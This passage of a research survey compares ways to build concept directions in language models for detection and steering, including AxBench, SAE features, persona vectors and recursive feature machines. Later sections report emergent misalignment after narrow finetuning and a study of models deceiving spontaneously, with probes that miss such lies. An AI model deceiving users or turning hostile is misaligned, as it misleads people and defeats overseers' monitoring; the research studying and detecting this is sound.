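Suppose these three senses have perpendicular directions of length one, and the activation for the bare word mixes them with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The result has a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the electrical sense, 0.49 with the legal one and 0.32 with the price. Someone who used it to detect criminal accusations would mostly detect electricity. In a real model, the activation might represent only one sense, but the user still wouldn't have chosen which.

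A longer phrase such as "criminal charge" fixes this problem, but it doesn't say what to compare the concept with. Examples do both. Someone who wants a direction for "discipline" could write any of these pairs:

| Positive example | Contrast example | What the pair separates |
|---|---|---|
| She practised every morning before work. | She practised when she felt like it. | Regular effort from occasional effort |
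| She practised every morning before work. | She practised every morning because her father made her. | Self-control from obedience |
| The teacher kept him in at break for talking. | The teacher ignored his talking. | Punishment from leniency |
| She teaches linguistics. | She teaches on Tuesdays. | A field of study from a timetable |

The first two rows have the same positive example, and only the contrasting example shows whether regular practice is enough or must also be voluntary. None of the pairs contains the word "discipline", so the direction is less likely to represent only the word. But twenty sentences about music practice might produce a direction for music lessons. Using only the concept's name in a fixed prompt largely avoids this problem.

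### Learning a token from definitions

Definitions specify more than a name and require fewer decisions than a set of examples. Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, collect several definitions of a concept and replace every mention of its name with a new token. They then adjust only that token's embedding e, the vector that enters the model's first layer, to minimise

−Σ log p(next token | preceding text, e)

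over all the definitions. The rest of the model stays frozen. With a single definition, the embedding could simply memorise the text, but with several it has to help predict all of them. The result is an input for use in prompts, so unlike the directions above, it can't directly serve as a probe for middle layers.

The method was tested on "recasting", a teaching technique. If a student says "she like reading", the teacher replies "She likes reading" and carries on without pointing out the mistake. The table shows how an 8-billion-parameter Llama model responded to 215 answers with mistakes and 91 without.

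| What the prompt contained | Recast a mistake | Corrected it explicitly | Corrected an answer without mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to correct | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| The word "recasting" | 17% | 78% | 70% |
| The learned token | 62% | 26% | 54% |
| The name and eight definitions | 94% | 6% | 90% |

Naming the technique made the model correct mistakes, but it usually did so explicitly, which recasting is supposed to avoid. The definitions got the model to correct mistakes implicitly, but they also led it to "correct" most answers that had no mistakes. With the definitions, only 63% of its replies included the follow-up question the prompt asked for, compared with 98% with the learned token.

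Definitions helped much less with "hallucinations", the usual term for false answers a model makes up. Telling the model not to produce them reduced made-up answers from 28.7% to 19.1% when the prompt used the ordinary word, and to 21.9% when it used the learned token. Correct answers also fell, from 25.1% to 15.5% with the word and 17.6% with the token, because the model declined to answer more often. Presumably the model had already learned enough associations with the word that the definitions added little.

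A token can't hold every detail of its definitions either. Sastre and Rosá trained a token on a long article about a fictional tower in Montevideo. The model then treated the token as the name of a famous landmark there, but often gave the wrong height and dates for it.

### Asking an agent for examples

A language model can also turn the name into examples. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) built an agent called HARP that takes a concept and writes 25 pairs of sentences that should differ only in one marked word or phrase. One pair for gender differs only in whether the doctor said "she" or "he" would call back. The agent then records the activations at the marked words and computes the difference in means. The later study of 1,036 pairs of opposites also starts from short descriptions, but expands them into stories.

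Balasubramanian and Feizi tested the agent on ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark discussed in the next section. Its directions had an average AUROC of 0.892 overall and 0.856 when the negative examples were closely related texts that avoided the concept. A language model trained to answer questions about activations scored 0.877 and 0.756. The comparison on closely related texts is less certain because each concept had only two to eight of them. The agent received descriptions such as "references to JSON objects and their properties in programming contexts", which are much more specific than "discipline".

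Steering with these directions was less successful. A language model judge gave the outputs an average of 0.78 out of 2 for expressing the concept, and 0.20 out of 2 when the score also included fluency and how well the output followed the instructions.

The agent did very well on gender. Balasubramanian and Feizi used models that other researchers had trained to assume, without saying so, that the user was male or female. The gender direction identified the assumed gender with 94% accuracy. But changing one word is enough to isolate gender, as in the earlier pronoun experiments, and that isn't true of self-control.

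Asking the agent for "discipline" also leaves it to choose the sense and the opposite. It writes new pairs for every request, so the same name could produce different directions. However, its instructions require it to explain how it defined the two sides and what kinds of pairs it used, so a user who meant self-control can see if the agent wrote about punishment. This is much harder to tell from a direction computed from the word alone.

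## Five hundred described concepts: the AxBench comparison with discovered features

Researchers who compute concept directions usually test them on their own concepts and texts, which makes it hard to tell which method works best. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares about a dozen methods by giving them the same one-line descriptions of 500 concepts, then scoring them on detecting each concept in a text and on steering a model to bring the concept into its answers. Some of the methods compute a direction from example texts, and others use an SAE feature. A few, such as prompting the model, don't use activations.

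Wu and colleagues studied two versions of Google's Gemma 2 trained to follow instructions, one with 2 billion parameters and one with 9 billion. They recorded activations at two layers of each model and drew 500 descriptions for each layer, so their averages cover four lists of concepts. The descriptions, such as "biographical information about a person" and "layout attributes in a UI design context", come from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features under labels written by language models.

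### From a description to example texts

For each description, the pipeline produces 144 training texts:

1. GPT-4o mini, the generator model, decides whether the concept belongs to ordinary text, code or mathematics, and the pipeline draws questions and tasks of that kind.
2. GPT-4o mini answers 72 of them and works the concept into each answer, while trying not to copy words from the description. These answers are the positive set.
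3. The Gemma model answers 72 questions and tasks drawn from all three kinds, with no mention of the concept. These answers are the contrast set, and all the concepts share them to save money.

This recipe costs less than a cent per concept, but the positive and contrast texts also differ in ways unrelated to the concept. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive texts and Gemma wrote the contrast texts, so a direction may partly represent the difference between the two models' writing. For a code concept, every positive text involves code, while about 85% of the contrast texts don't. The shared contrast set probably also makes the directions for different concepts more alike, as a shared set did for the non-moral directions in the study of six moral foundations.

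The test set adds a harder kind of contrast text, the hard negative. GPT-4o mini lists words related to the concept, looks for any with an unrelated second meaning, and writes an answer that uses one in that second sense. For apple trees, it might use "branch" to mean the branch of a bank. A method that reacts to the word alone will score this answer too high. The prompt tells GPT-4o mini to skip vague or very technical descriptions, so these may get no hard negatives.

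Hard negatives can have little effect on the average score when each concept has only a few, as in Balasubramanian and Feizi's test. Suppose four of a test's 40 negatives are hard. A detector that always scores positives above the 36 easy negatives, and guesses on the four hard ones, has an AUROC of (36 + 4 × 0.5)/40 = 0.95. That is higher than any average in the AxBench results, so we can't tell from the averages whether a method distinguishes the two senses.

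### Scoring the two tasks

For detection, most methods score every token, and those scores must then be reduced to one for the whole text. Wu and colleagues describe taking the highest token score in one part of their paper and the average in another. The choice may matter, since Sadeghi and Becker found that reading only the last token separated truthfulness and sentiment labels better than taking the highest score in all three of their models.

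For steering, the model answers ten everyday instructions per concept while a method pushes it towards the concept. GPT-4o mini rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept, how closely it relates to the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. Wu and colleagues try 14 strengths for each concept, choose the best one using five of the instructions, and report its score on the other five.

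An answer scores 0 if any of its three ratings is 0, and from 1 to 2 otherwise. An average of 0.239 therefore means that only 12–24% of answers received no zeros.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
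| Bag of words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Top component of randomly paired differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoReFT finetuning | not applicable | 0.741 |
| LoRA finetuning | not applicable | 0.615 |

In the detection column, prompting means that GPT-4o mini reads the text and rates how strongly the concept is present. In the steering column, it means that GPT-4o mini writes a prompt instructing Gemma to include the concept, even where it seems out of place. LoRA and LoReFT are finetuning methods that train a small number of extra parameters, which LoRA uses to adjust the model's weights and LoReFT uses to edit its activations.

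ReFT-r1 is a method that Wu and colleagues introduced to do both tasks with one direction w. During training, it adds w to the activations, with a strength s equal to the average of the k highest token scores in the text. It then minimises

−Σ log p(next token | preceding text, h + sw) + λ Σ |scores outside the top k|

The first term rewards a direction that makes the model more likely to write the positive texts. The second pushes the scores of most tokens towards zero, so the direction responds to only a few of them.

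### How far counting words gets

Differences among the top three detection methods were not statistically significant. The bag-of-words score is more surprising, because that method uses none of Gemma's activations. It splits each text at the spaces, counts the words and fits a logistic regression to the counts. It scored the positive text above the negative one in 91.4% of pairs, compared with 94.2% for the difference in means, so using the activations removed only about a third of the misranked pairs.

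Wu and colleagues say this baseline exploits statistical biases in text that language models generate. The instruction not to copy the description doesn't prevent this, since it is hard to write about apple trees without words like "orchard" and "fruit". Differences between GPT-4o mini's wording and Gemma's could also help the baseline.

The remaining advantage of activations may come from similarities between words rather than a deeper representation of the concept. The word counter learns nothing about "cider" if that word isn't in its training texts, but the model's activation for "cider" probably already resembles the one for "apple". Static word vectors might help in the same way, so the later tests on emotion and pain use them as a control.

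Vocabulary is also a good guide to many of the concepts. For example, a detector that responds to C++ variable declarations is correctly detecting C++ syntax. The high scores are good evidence that generated examples can define this kind of concept, but much weaker evidence about fairness, which can be present in a text that never uses the usual words for it.

### Good detectors that steer badly

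The linear probe was nearly the best detector, but only 5–10% of its steered answers received no zero scores, compared with 45–89% for prompting. Similarly, choosing the SAE feature that best separated the labelled training texts raised detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

The difference in means steered more than twice as well as the probe, although the two were equally good at detection. This fits the finding that steering works better with directions that are closer to the difference in means than the best probe is. Sadeghi and Becker tested this for truthfulness and sentiment at ten layers in each of three models, and it held in 59 of the 60 combinations.

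One reason may be that most small changes to a model's activations have little effect on its later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* tests this for 50 concepts in four models. It uses a measure called capacity, which estimates how much a small push along a direction changes the model's predictions, whether or not the change is related to the concept. The directions with substantial capacity in a given context amount to about 1% of the dimensions. Difference-in-means directions had 26% more capacity than those from linear probes, and 90% more than random ones.

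The paper then introduces causal probes, which are linear probes trained to use only the 128 directions with the most capacity. Their detection accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary linear probes, but their median steering score was higher, by between 17% in a Llama model and 118% in a Gemma model. So the ordinary probes got their extra accuracy from parts of the activation that have little effect on what the model writes.

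A push can change the output without promoting the right concept, so capacity is only part of the explanation. Pushes that left the text fluent mostly raised the probability of words that were already likely. The researchers also calculated the best direction for the same concept in different contexts, and in most of the models the cosine similarity between these directions was below 0.2, so a fixed direction is a compromise between contexts. This may be part of the reason prompting does better, since a prompted model can adjust where and how it uses the concept to fit the context.

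### Directions without new examples

Wu and colleagues also found that shortcuts for obtaining directions reduce detection performance less than steering performance. In one experiment, they trained a model to convert a description directly into a ReFT-r1 direction, then tested it on 500 descriptions it had not seen in training. In another, they fitted a linear map between the two Gemma models and used it to transfer directions from one to the other. The table shows results at layer 20 of both models.

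| Source of the direction | 2B detection | 2B steering | 9B detection | 9B steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concept's own examples | 0.965 | 0.509 | 0.966 | 0.630 |
| Its description alone | 0.945 | 0.415 | 0.965 | 0.466 |
| The other model's direction | 0.954 | 0.444 | 0.974 | 0.541 |

The second row is evidence on whether a phrase can replace example sentences. For detection, a phrase works almost as well, at least for concepts like these, once someone has collected examples of thousands of other concepts. For steering, using a phrase instead of examples lowers the score by about a fifth in the smaller model and a quarter in the larger one.

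Sadeghi and Becker carried directions between models from three different companies, using maps they fitted on neutral text. Probes kept 81–91% of their advantage over guessing. Mean-difference directions kept less of their steering effect in 11 of 12 pairs of models, but nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the thresholds set in advance.

### Catching up with prompting

ReFT-r1 came close to prompting at the earlier layer of the smaller Gemma model, scoring 0.633 compared with 0.698. In the larger model it scored 0.630 and 0.401 at the two layers, while prompting scored about 1.07 on both lists of concepts. A model that follows instructions better also responds better to a prompt about a concept such as apple trees, so a direction has to steer that model more effectively to match prompting.

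*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) changed the training to narrow this gap. It pairs each answer that contains the concept with an answer to the same instruction that doesn't. The training aims for a direction that makes the first answer more likely than the second when added to the activations, and does the reverse when removed. The new objective outperformed earlier steering objectives in Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, but prompting was still better at introducing a concept. The learned directions had an advantage in suppressing a concept, because they kept working under adversarial prompts that made an ordinary instruction fail.

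Some concepts may also need more than one direction. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, studied six with many possible values, including animals, countries and days of the week. They represented a concept by a central point b plus several directions L along which its examples vary:

p = Lz + b

Steering the model involves choosing random values for z and moving the activation part of the way towards p. The test is whether the text is about the intended concept, such as animals, and whether repeated samples produce a wide range of animals. Steering with these flat regions was more reliable than steering with single directions, but most of the advantage came from b, the average activation of the positive examples. None of the ten methods consistently beat prompting.

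### The case for SAE features

The AxBench results hurt the reputation of SAEs, but the poor scores were partly due to the feature labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's automatic labels are skewed towards single tokens and often miss more abstract concepts. A feature with the wrong label is tested on a concept it never represented. This seems to have happened often, since the score rises from 0.695 to 0.917 when features are selected using labelled texts. For the smaller Gemma model, the SAEs were also trained on the base version, while the test used the instruction-tuned version.

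But better labels for what activates a feature don't solve the steering problem. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish features that respond to certain input from features that produce certain output. One feature in an early layer is active on the word "primary". When they amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as though it had just read "primary". Amplifying a feature for hair in a later layer produced sensible sentences about a girl's hair. They scored features separately for input and output, and few did well on both.

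Their output score takes only one run of the model to compute. They amplify the feature after the words "In my experience," and check whether the words most closely linked to it become likely. On AxBench concepts for the larger Gemma model, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 gave steering scores of 0.546 and 0.470 at the two layers. In the original benchmark, SAEs scored 0.191 and 0.140, and ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 and 0.401.

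This comparison is less favourable to SAEs than it looks, for two reasons. Arad and colleagues already got 0.293 and 0.387 without any filter, so much of the improvement must come from other differences in how they steered. The filter also drops concepts from the average, while the scores for ReFT-r1 and prompting cover all 500. Filtering helps someone looking for any feature that steers well, but someone who wants a particular concept may only learn that its feature steers badly.

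*From Input to Output* (2026) accounts for the dropped concepts by measuring the steering score at every level of coverage, from a few concepts to all 500. Its filter uses descriptions of both what activates a feature and what the feature does. In the smaller Gemma model, this filter did 30.5% better than filtering by the output score and 23.2% better than no filter. If both percentages refer to the same measure, filtering by the output score did slightly worse than no filter.

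The strongest defence came in May 2026, when Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with human ones in *Steering LLMs?*. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". They predicted that a post had a given tag when a feature was active on more than a threshold share of its tokens. After removing rare tags, as well as features with an output score below 0.001, they kept the 50 best matches between features and tags in each forum.

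With these features, steering scores for several forums were about equal to the LoRA scores that AxBench reported for the larger Gemma model, 0.602 and 0.580. Prompting still scored higher overall, but the SAE features nearly matched it on the concept rating. Removing the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement seems to come from matching features to human labels.

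The protocol differed from AxBench in several ways that affect the comparison:

| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 500 automatic labels per layer | Up to 50 best-matching tags per forum |
| Layers of the 9B model | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Instructions per concept | 10, half for choosing the strength | 20, with repeated cross-validation |
| Main SAE intervention | Adds the feature's direction | Sets the feature to a fixed value |

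The choice of concepts probably matters most. Popular tags are simpler than labels such as "statements about the nature and condition of entities", and prompting also scored higher on the tags. A tag is kept only if some feature matches it well, so the result shows that good SAE features exist for some concepts, but not that a user will find one for a given concept. Jørgensen and Hansen say their method also differs from AxBench in choosing a separate steering strength for each feature, although the AxBench paper describes doing this for every concept. They didn't manage to steer a Llama model well with its SAEs.

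Their sample outputs give an idea of what a good steering score means. When asked for the French for "good evening", the model with an amplified alcohol feature answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking, which scored 1.5 out of 2. With a cavalry feature amplified, the model rewrote a sentence about a chicken as one about a horse, and the judge, GPT-4o mini, gave it 0 for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students gave some outputs higher scores than the judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method over another.

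*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also reports better AxBench scores after selecting features by their effect on the model's confidence in its next token. Together, these studies make it hard to argue that SAE features are inherently bad for steering. But selecting them well takes extra tests, and the most successful selection relied on labelled posts. These posts in effect served as a positive set for choosing a direction from an existing list instead of computing a new one.

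### Known and unknown concepts

AxBench starts with a concept and tests how well a method finds a direction for it, a task that Peng and colleagues argue SAEs are not suited to. They point to a second large test with the same structure, by Kantamneni and colleagues, which included 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained on the original activations, even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong.

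In the successes they cite, researchers are looking for a concept they don't yet know. For example, researchers who want to know what makes people click on news headlines can train an SAE on vector representations of the headlines, pick out the features that predict clicks and have a language model name them. In one study, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than using topic models or asking a language model directly, and raters found them more helpful. Another study looked for features that predict which chatbot answers people prefer, and found that toxic answers often won.

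An unreliable feature also does less harm in this kind of work. Once a feature has led a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, the researcher can label which headlines are about protests and test the idea without the SAE. A feature that misses half of the protest headlines may still lead to a correct hypothesis, even though it would be a poor protest detector.

Peng and colleagues discuss a possible objection that the most important uses of interpretability involve known concepts. For example, a company that wants to stop its model from flattering users already knows what it is looking for. Peng and colleagues reply that many other research questions, such as which details of a court hearing influence a judge's bail decision, don't start with a list of concepts. The Stack Exchange results suggest that SAE features can sometimes work for known concepts too, so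 the distinction between known and unknown concepts is better treated as advice about which method to try first than as a limit on what SAE features can do.

The two approaches also work well together. An SAE can reveal a concept that nobody had thought of, and generated examples can then give it a more accurate direction. Wu and colleagues generated examples for about 16,000 SAE labels in each Gemma model and released a direction for each label. At their quoted price of $0.008 per concept, the examples for one model would cost about $130. These directions cover only the concepts that the automatic labels describe.

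## Character traits defined by instructions to the model

In AxBench, the positive and contrast texts came from different models, which could affect the directions. For character traits, researchers can avoid this by having the model they are studying write both sets. For example, they tell it to flatter the user, then tell it to be frank, and compare its activations on the two sets of answers. This suits traits because a trait is a way of behaving, and a sentence can be about flattery without flattering anyone. But a model may represent flattery differently when it is told to flatter than when it does so unprompted.

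### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the usual recipe in 2025 and called the resulting directions persona vectors. The user supplies only a trait's name and a short description. A language model expands these into opposed system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation), questions that should bring out the trait, and a rubric for scoring the answers. *Persona Matters* (2026) follows the recipe for seven traits relevant to education:

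1. Five instructions encourage the trait and five encourage its opposite.
2. The model answers 20 questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. A second model scores the answers from 0 to 100. The researchers keep an answer only if it scores at least 50 for the intended behaviour and at least 50 for coherence.
4. They average the activations over the tokens of each answer and compute the difference in means at a layer about halfway through the model.

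Since nobody has to write examples, the method is easy to repeat for other traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies it to 53 traits. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) starts from 240 traits, including "speculative" and "acerbic", and collects 2,400 answers for each side of every trait.

The instructions add details to the short description of a trait, and these details become part of its definition. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adapts the method to models that only continue text, by describing a character called Alex and asking what Alex would do. In one pair for "evil", the positive description compares Alex's actions to chess moves aimed at making others suffer, and dwells on his quiet malice. The negative description is one plain sentence about his strong ethical compass. If the model's continuations copy the tone of these descriptions, the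 direction will partly represent a melodramatic style as well as evil.

*PERSONA* (2026) tested whether it matters which language model writes the instructions, and found that vectors based on instructions from several models steered about equally well. This doesn't show that the vectors have the same direction, since different directions can have similar effects on steering.

The subject model also limits what the examples can contain. *Neural Transparency* (2025) notes that models refused to act out some traits more often than others, which left fewer answers to average and may have made the vectors for those traits less faithful. It also tested whether the vectors measure degrees of a trait. A language model wrote 25 system prompts per trait, five at each of five levels, and the projections onto the vectors rose roughly in line with the level. But a prompt that asks for more flattery probably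 also uses stronger words, so the projections could be tracking the wording of the prompt.

### Predicting what finetuning will do

A model's character can also change without any instruction. Finetuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make a model hostile or unethical on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Chen and colleagues proposed using persona vectors to find the responsible training examples before finetuning. For a prompt x with training answer y, they compute

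score = v · (a(x, y) − a(x, y′))

where a is the average activation over an answer and y′ is the answer the model would have given anyway. Suppose a training answer projects to 5 on the "evil" direction. If the model's own answer projects to 1, the score is 4, and training on the example should push the model towards the trait. If the prompt asks for a villain's speech and the model's own answer also projects to 5, the score is 0, because the example teaches it nothing new.

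Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) show in *Concept Influence* that this formula roughly approximates an influence function, a standard estimate of how the trained model would change if one training example were given more weight. They derive the formula by ignoring the curvature of the training loss and how the activations depend on the model's weights, and by replacing the loss gradient with the difference between the two answers. Scoring 1,000 examples with the formula took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 for influence functions. Leaving out the model's own answer cut the time to 57 seconds.

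Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, for the traits "evil" and "sycophancy". Each of the four finetuning sets was half ordinary examples and half bad ones. They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest scores, retrained the model and had a judge model rate the trait from 0 to 100. For "evil", the projection scores beat influence functions on medical advice and strange opinions. They were much less reliable on school maths problems with wrong solutions, where the version without the model's own answer sometimes failed completely. Wrong arithmetic doesn't sound evil, so it may project only weakly onto a direction computed from answers that do.

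Their own method, which traces how each training example would change the projection onto the persona vector, did best throughout but is as slow as an influence function. The ranking also revealed a problem hidden in the full data set. Training on all of the insecure code gave an "evil" score of about 1, while training on only the highest-ranked examples gave a score roughly ten times that.

They then tried the scores on real training data, a set of volunteer-written conversations, of which 2–3% were toxic. Finetuning a Qwen 2 model on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When finetuned on only the safest 5%, as ranked by the version of the score that doesn't use the model's own answer, the model still reached 67, and its "evil" score was 0.8. These "evil" scores are all very low, so the practical gain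 was mostly needing less data.

### Recursive feature machines

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) is the largest test of concepts defined by instructions, covering 512 concepts in five classes. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* lists examples such as fear of buttons, expertise in medieval history, a boastful mood, a love of Boston and the persona of Ada Lovelace.

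The method uses a recursive feature machine (RFM). An RFM fits a more flexible predictor than a linear classifier and then extracts the direction that affects its predictions most:

1. Fit a predictor f that gives values near 1 for activations in the positive set and near 0 for those in the contrast set. Each prediction is a weighted sum over the training examples, in which nearby examples count more.
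2. At each training activation aᵢ, compute the predictor's gradient ∇f(aᵢ).
3. Average the outer products of the gradients: M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(aᵢ)∇f(aᵢ)ᵀ
4. Fit the predictor again, with the squared distance between two activations a and b now defined as (a − b)ᵀM(a − b). Differences that affected the earlier predictions now count for more.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, then take the leading eigenvector of M as the concept direction.

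Suppose each activation vector has two coordinates and the gradients at four training points are (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Their average is (0, 0), but the average of their outer products is the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, so the leading direction is (1, 0). In the next round, a difference of 1 in the first coordinate counts as much as a difference of 2 in the second.

The flexible predictor can learn concepts that no flat boundary separates, but the direction extracted from it may not represent them. In the earlier example with tigers and zebras in opposite corners, the predictor could learn which animals have stripes, but by symmetry M would weight both coordinates equally, so there would be no leading direction to extract.

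### Defining 512 concepts with one-line roles

*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) uses prompts that ask for the model's thoughts on each of 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it". Half of the prompts begin with a role, such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage", and the rest have none. The activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

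This contrast is looser than the one for persona vectors, where both sets follow an instruction. Here only the positive set does, so the direction for fear of marriage may partly represent playing a role of any kind. The role also affects some answers more than others. In an example from Davarmanesh and colleagues, telling a model to be afraid of snakes changes its answer to "What is your greatest fear?" but hardly affects its answer about the colour of the sky.

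Every prompt ends with the same few formatting tokens, which mark the start of the model's turn. The choice among these tokens mattered a great deal. The table shows the share of concepts Davarmanesh and colleagues could steer in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Class | Marker that opens the header | Marker that closes it (original choice) | Token chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 10.3% | 72.7% |
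| Love of a place | 76.7% | 20.0% | 77.9% |
| Personas | 46.4% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Experts | 36.3% | 54.7% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 72.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Average | 61.3% | 49.3% | 78.2% |

For the last column, they picked the token at each layer that attended most to the role. Attention is the mechanism that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. They then replaced the yes-or-no labels with the amount of attention, so that prompts where the role made little difference counted for less, and the success rate rose to about 95%. With the original choice, someone might have concluded that the model had no usable representation of most fears, so a failure to steer is weak evidence that a concept is missing.

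Beaglehole and colleagues report that newer and larger models were easier to steer. They also compared RFM with simpler methods. When they steered two models to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript, a judge model rated RFM highest, followed by the other methods that learn from labels. Steering with principal components never produced a valid translation. The researchers ran 15 of the programs given top marks, and 14 worked. For translation between human languages, all the methods did about equally well.

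A smaller demonstration steered a Llama model between two people named Newton, the physicist Isaac and the American footballer Cam. When steered towards Cam with RFM and asked what Newton was known for, the model described a football career. When steered towards Cam with linear regression, it described Isaac's laws of motion and then said he had invented baseball. RFM was also imperfect. When steered towards Isaac, the model described "Cam Newton" as a mathematician born in 1646.

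RFM can also learn from graded labels. Beaglehole and colleagues trained it on the star ratings of Amazon reviews and used the resulting direction to steer the model's own reviews of 100 average items. Varying the steering strength produced mildly positive and mildly negative reviews as well as extreme ones. They present the use of graded labels as an advantage over methods that need two classes, but ordinary linear regression can use star ratings too.

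### Monitoring with the same directions

Beaglehole and colleagues detect a concept by finding directions at every layer and training a second predictor to combine the projections onto them. The table gives F1 scores for detectors that use the activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and for two models asked directly.

| Detector | Harmful tasks | Toxic messages | Untruthful text |
|---|---|---|---|
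| RFM at both stages | 0.833 | 0.751 | 0.898 |
| Linear regression at both stages | 0.825 | 0.754 | 0.906 |
| The Llama model's own judgment | 0.426 | 0.588 | 0.892 |
| GPT-4o's judgment | 0.127 | 0.544 | 0.899 |

RFM is better at steering but has no clear advantage at detection here. Beaglehole and colleagues conclude that models have knowledge that their answers don't show. This may be true, but the detectors learned from labelled examples what each data set counts as harmful or toxic, while the models had to use the meanings they had already learned for those words. The gap between detectors and models nearly disappears for untruthful text, where people are less likely to disagree about the definition.

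### Company reports as a graded test

A detector's score may show whether a text contains a concept without measuring how much of it the text contains. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, August 2026) tested this for environmental, social and governance content, the three headings under which companies report on their conduct. It used 2,000 sentences per heading from company reports and news articles, each labelled by three experts. These labels define the concept, although a fixed text around each sentence also directs the model's attention to it.

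The table shows the best accuracy for each method across the models they tested.

| Method | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier finetuned for the task | 0.957 | 0.934 | 0.897 |
| Linear probe | 0.951 | 0.922 | 0.864 |
| Weighted word counts | 0.883 | 0.865 | 0.856 |
| RFM directions | 0.940 | 0.868 | 0.846 |
| The model's own yes or no | 0.930 | 0.836 | 0.842 |

When Hazenoot and colleagues trained and tested both methods on the same sentences, the probe beat the first RFM direction in all 12 combinations of model and heading, by 4.3 percentage points on average. Five of the differences were statistically significant. With 100 labelled sentences, the probe matched RFM trained on 1,000 in seven of the 12 combinations. RFM was also more sensitive to the surrounding text: on governance, its accuracy varied by 7 to 9 points across seven versions of that text,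 while the probe's varied by 3 to 5.

But the comparison isn't quite fair to RFM. The probe had a second stage that learned how to weight each layer, while the RFM score was a plain average over layers. Beaglehole and colleagues trained a second stage for their own detectors, so the comparison tested RFM directions without part of the published method.

To test whether the scores measure degree, Hazenoot and colleagues assembled ten-sentence paragraphs and varied how many of the sentences were about the concept. The rank correlation between the score and that number was 0.82 to 0.93 for a probe that averaged over all tokens, and 0.41 to 0.83 for the average of the top five RFM directions. All the scores therefore carry some information about how much of a paragraph is about the concept. The experts gave only yes-or-no labels, so the data can't be used to test whether the scores also measure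 how strongly a single sentence is about it.

### Traits that nobody asked for

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of instructed and uninstructed traits, using deception as the trait. Luikham gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scenarios that each contained a fact, followed by a question about it. In one set, the system prompt told the model to be honest or to deceive. In the other, the scenario gave the model a reason to deceive but no instruction to, and a judge model labelled its responses. Luikham studied two kinds of deception, fabricating an answer and leaving something out.

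When Luikham computed directions from the answers, the instructed and spontaneous versions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. A cosine of 0.52 means that about 27% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. The true overlap may be larger, because even two samples of the same concept give differing directions, as the earlier reliability test showed. Luikham doesn't report how closely such samples agree for each kind of deception.

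Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred better to instructed deception than the reverse. A probe trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. The best probe trained on instructed deception reached 0.918 on spontaneous cases, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous cases. When the task also included classifying the kind of deception, probes trained on instructed answers correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, but nearly all the honest answers. A lie detector trained only on instructed lies would therefore miss many of the lies that matter in practice.

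Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces than instructed deception, so a probe that can find them also finds the more obvious ones. The labels may also matter, because those for instructed deception come from the prompt, and the probe can succeed by recognising what the model was told to do.

The instructed directions generally worked better for steering. The table shows how deceptive the judge rated the answers, on a scale of 0 to 100, before and after Luikham subtracted each direction.

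| Prompt | Deception | No steering | Minus instructed direction | Minus spontaneous direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a reason to deceive | Fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Gives a reason to deceive | Omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |
| Tells the model to deceive | Fabrication | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Tells the model to deceive | Omission | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |

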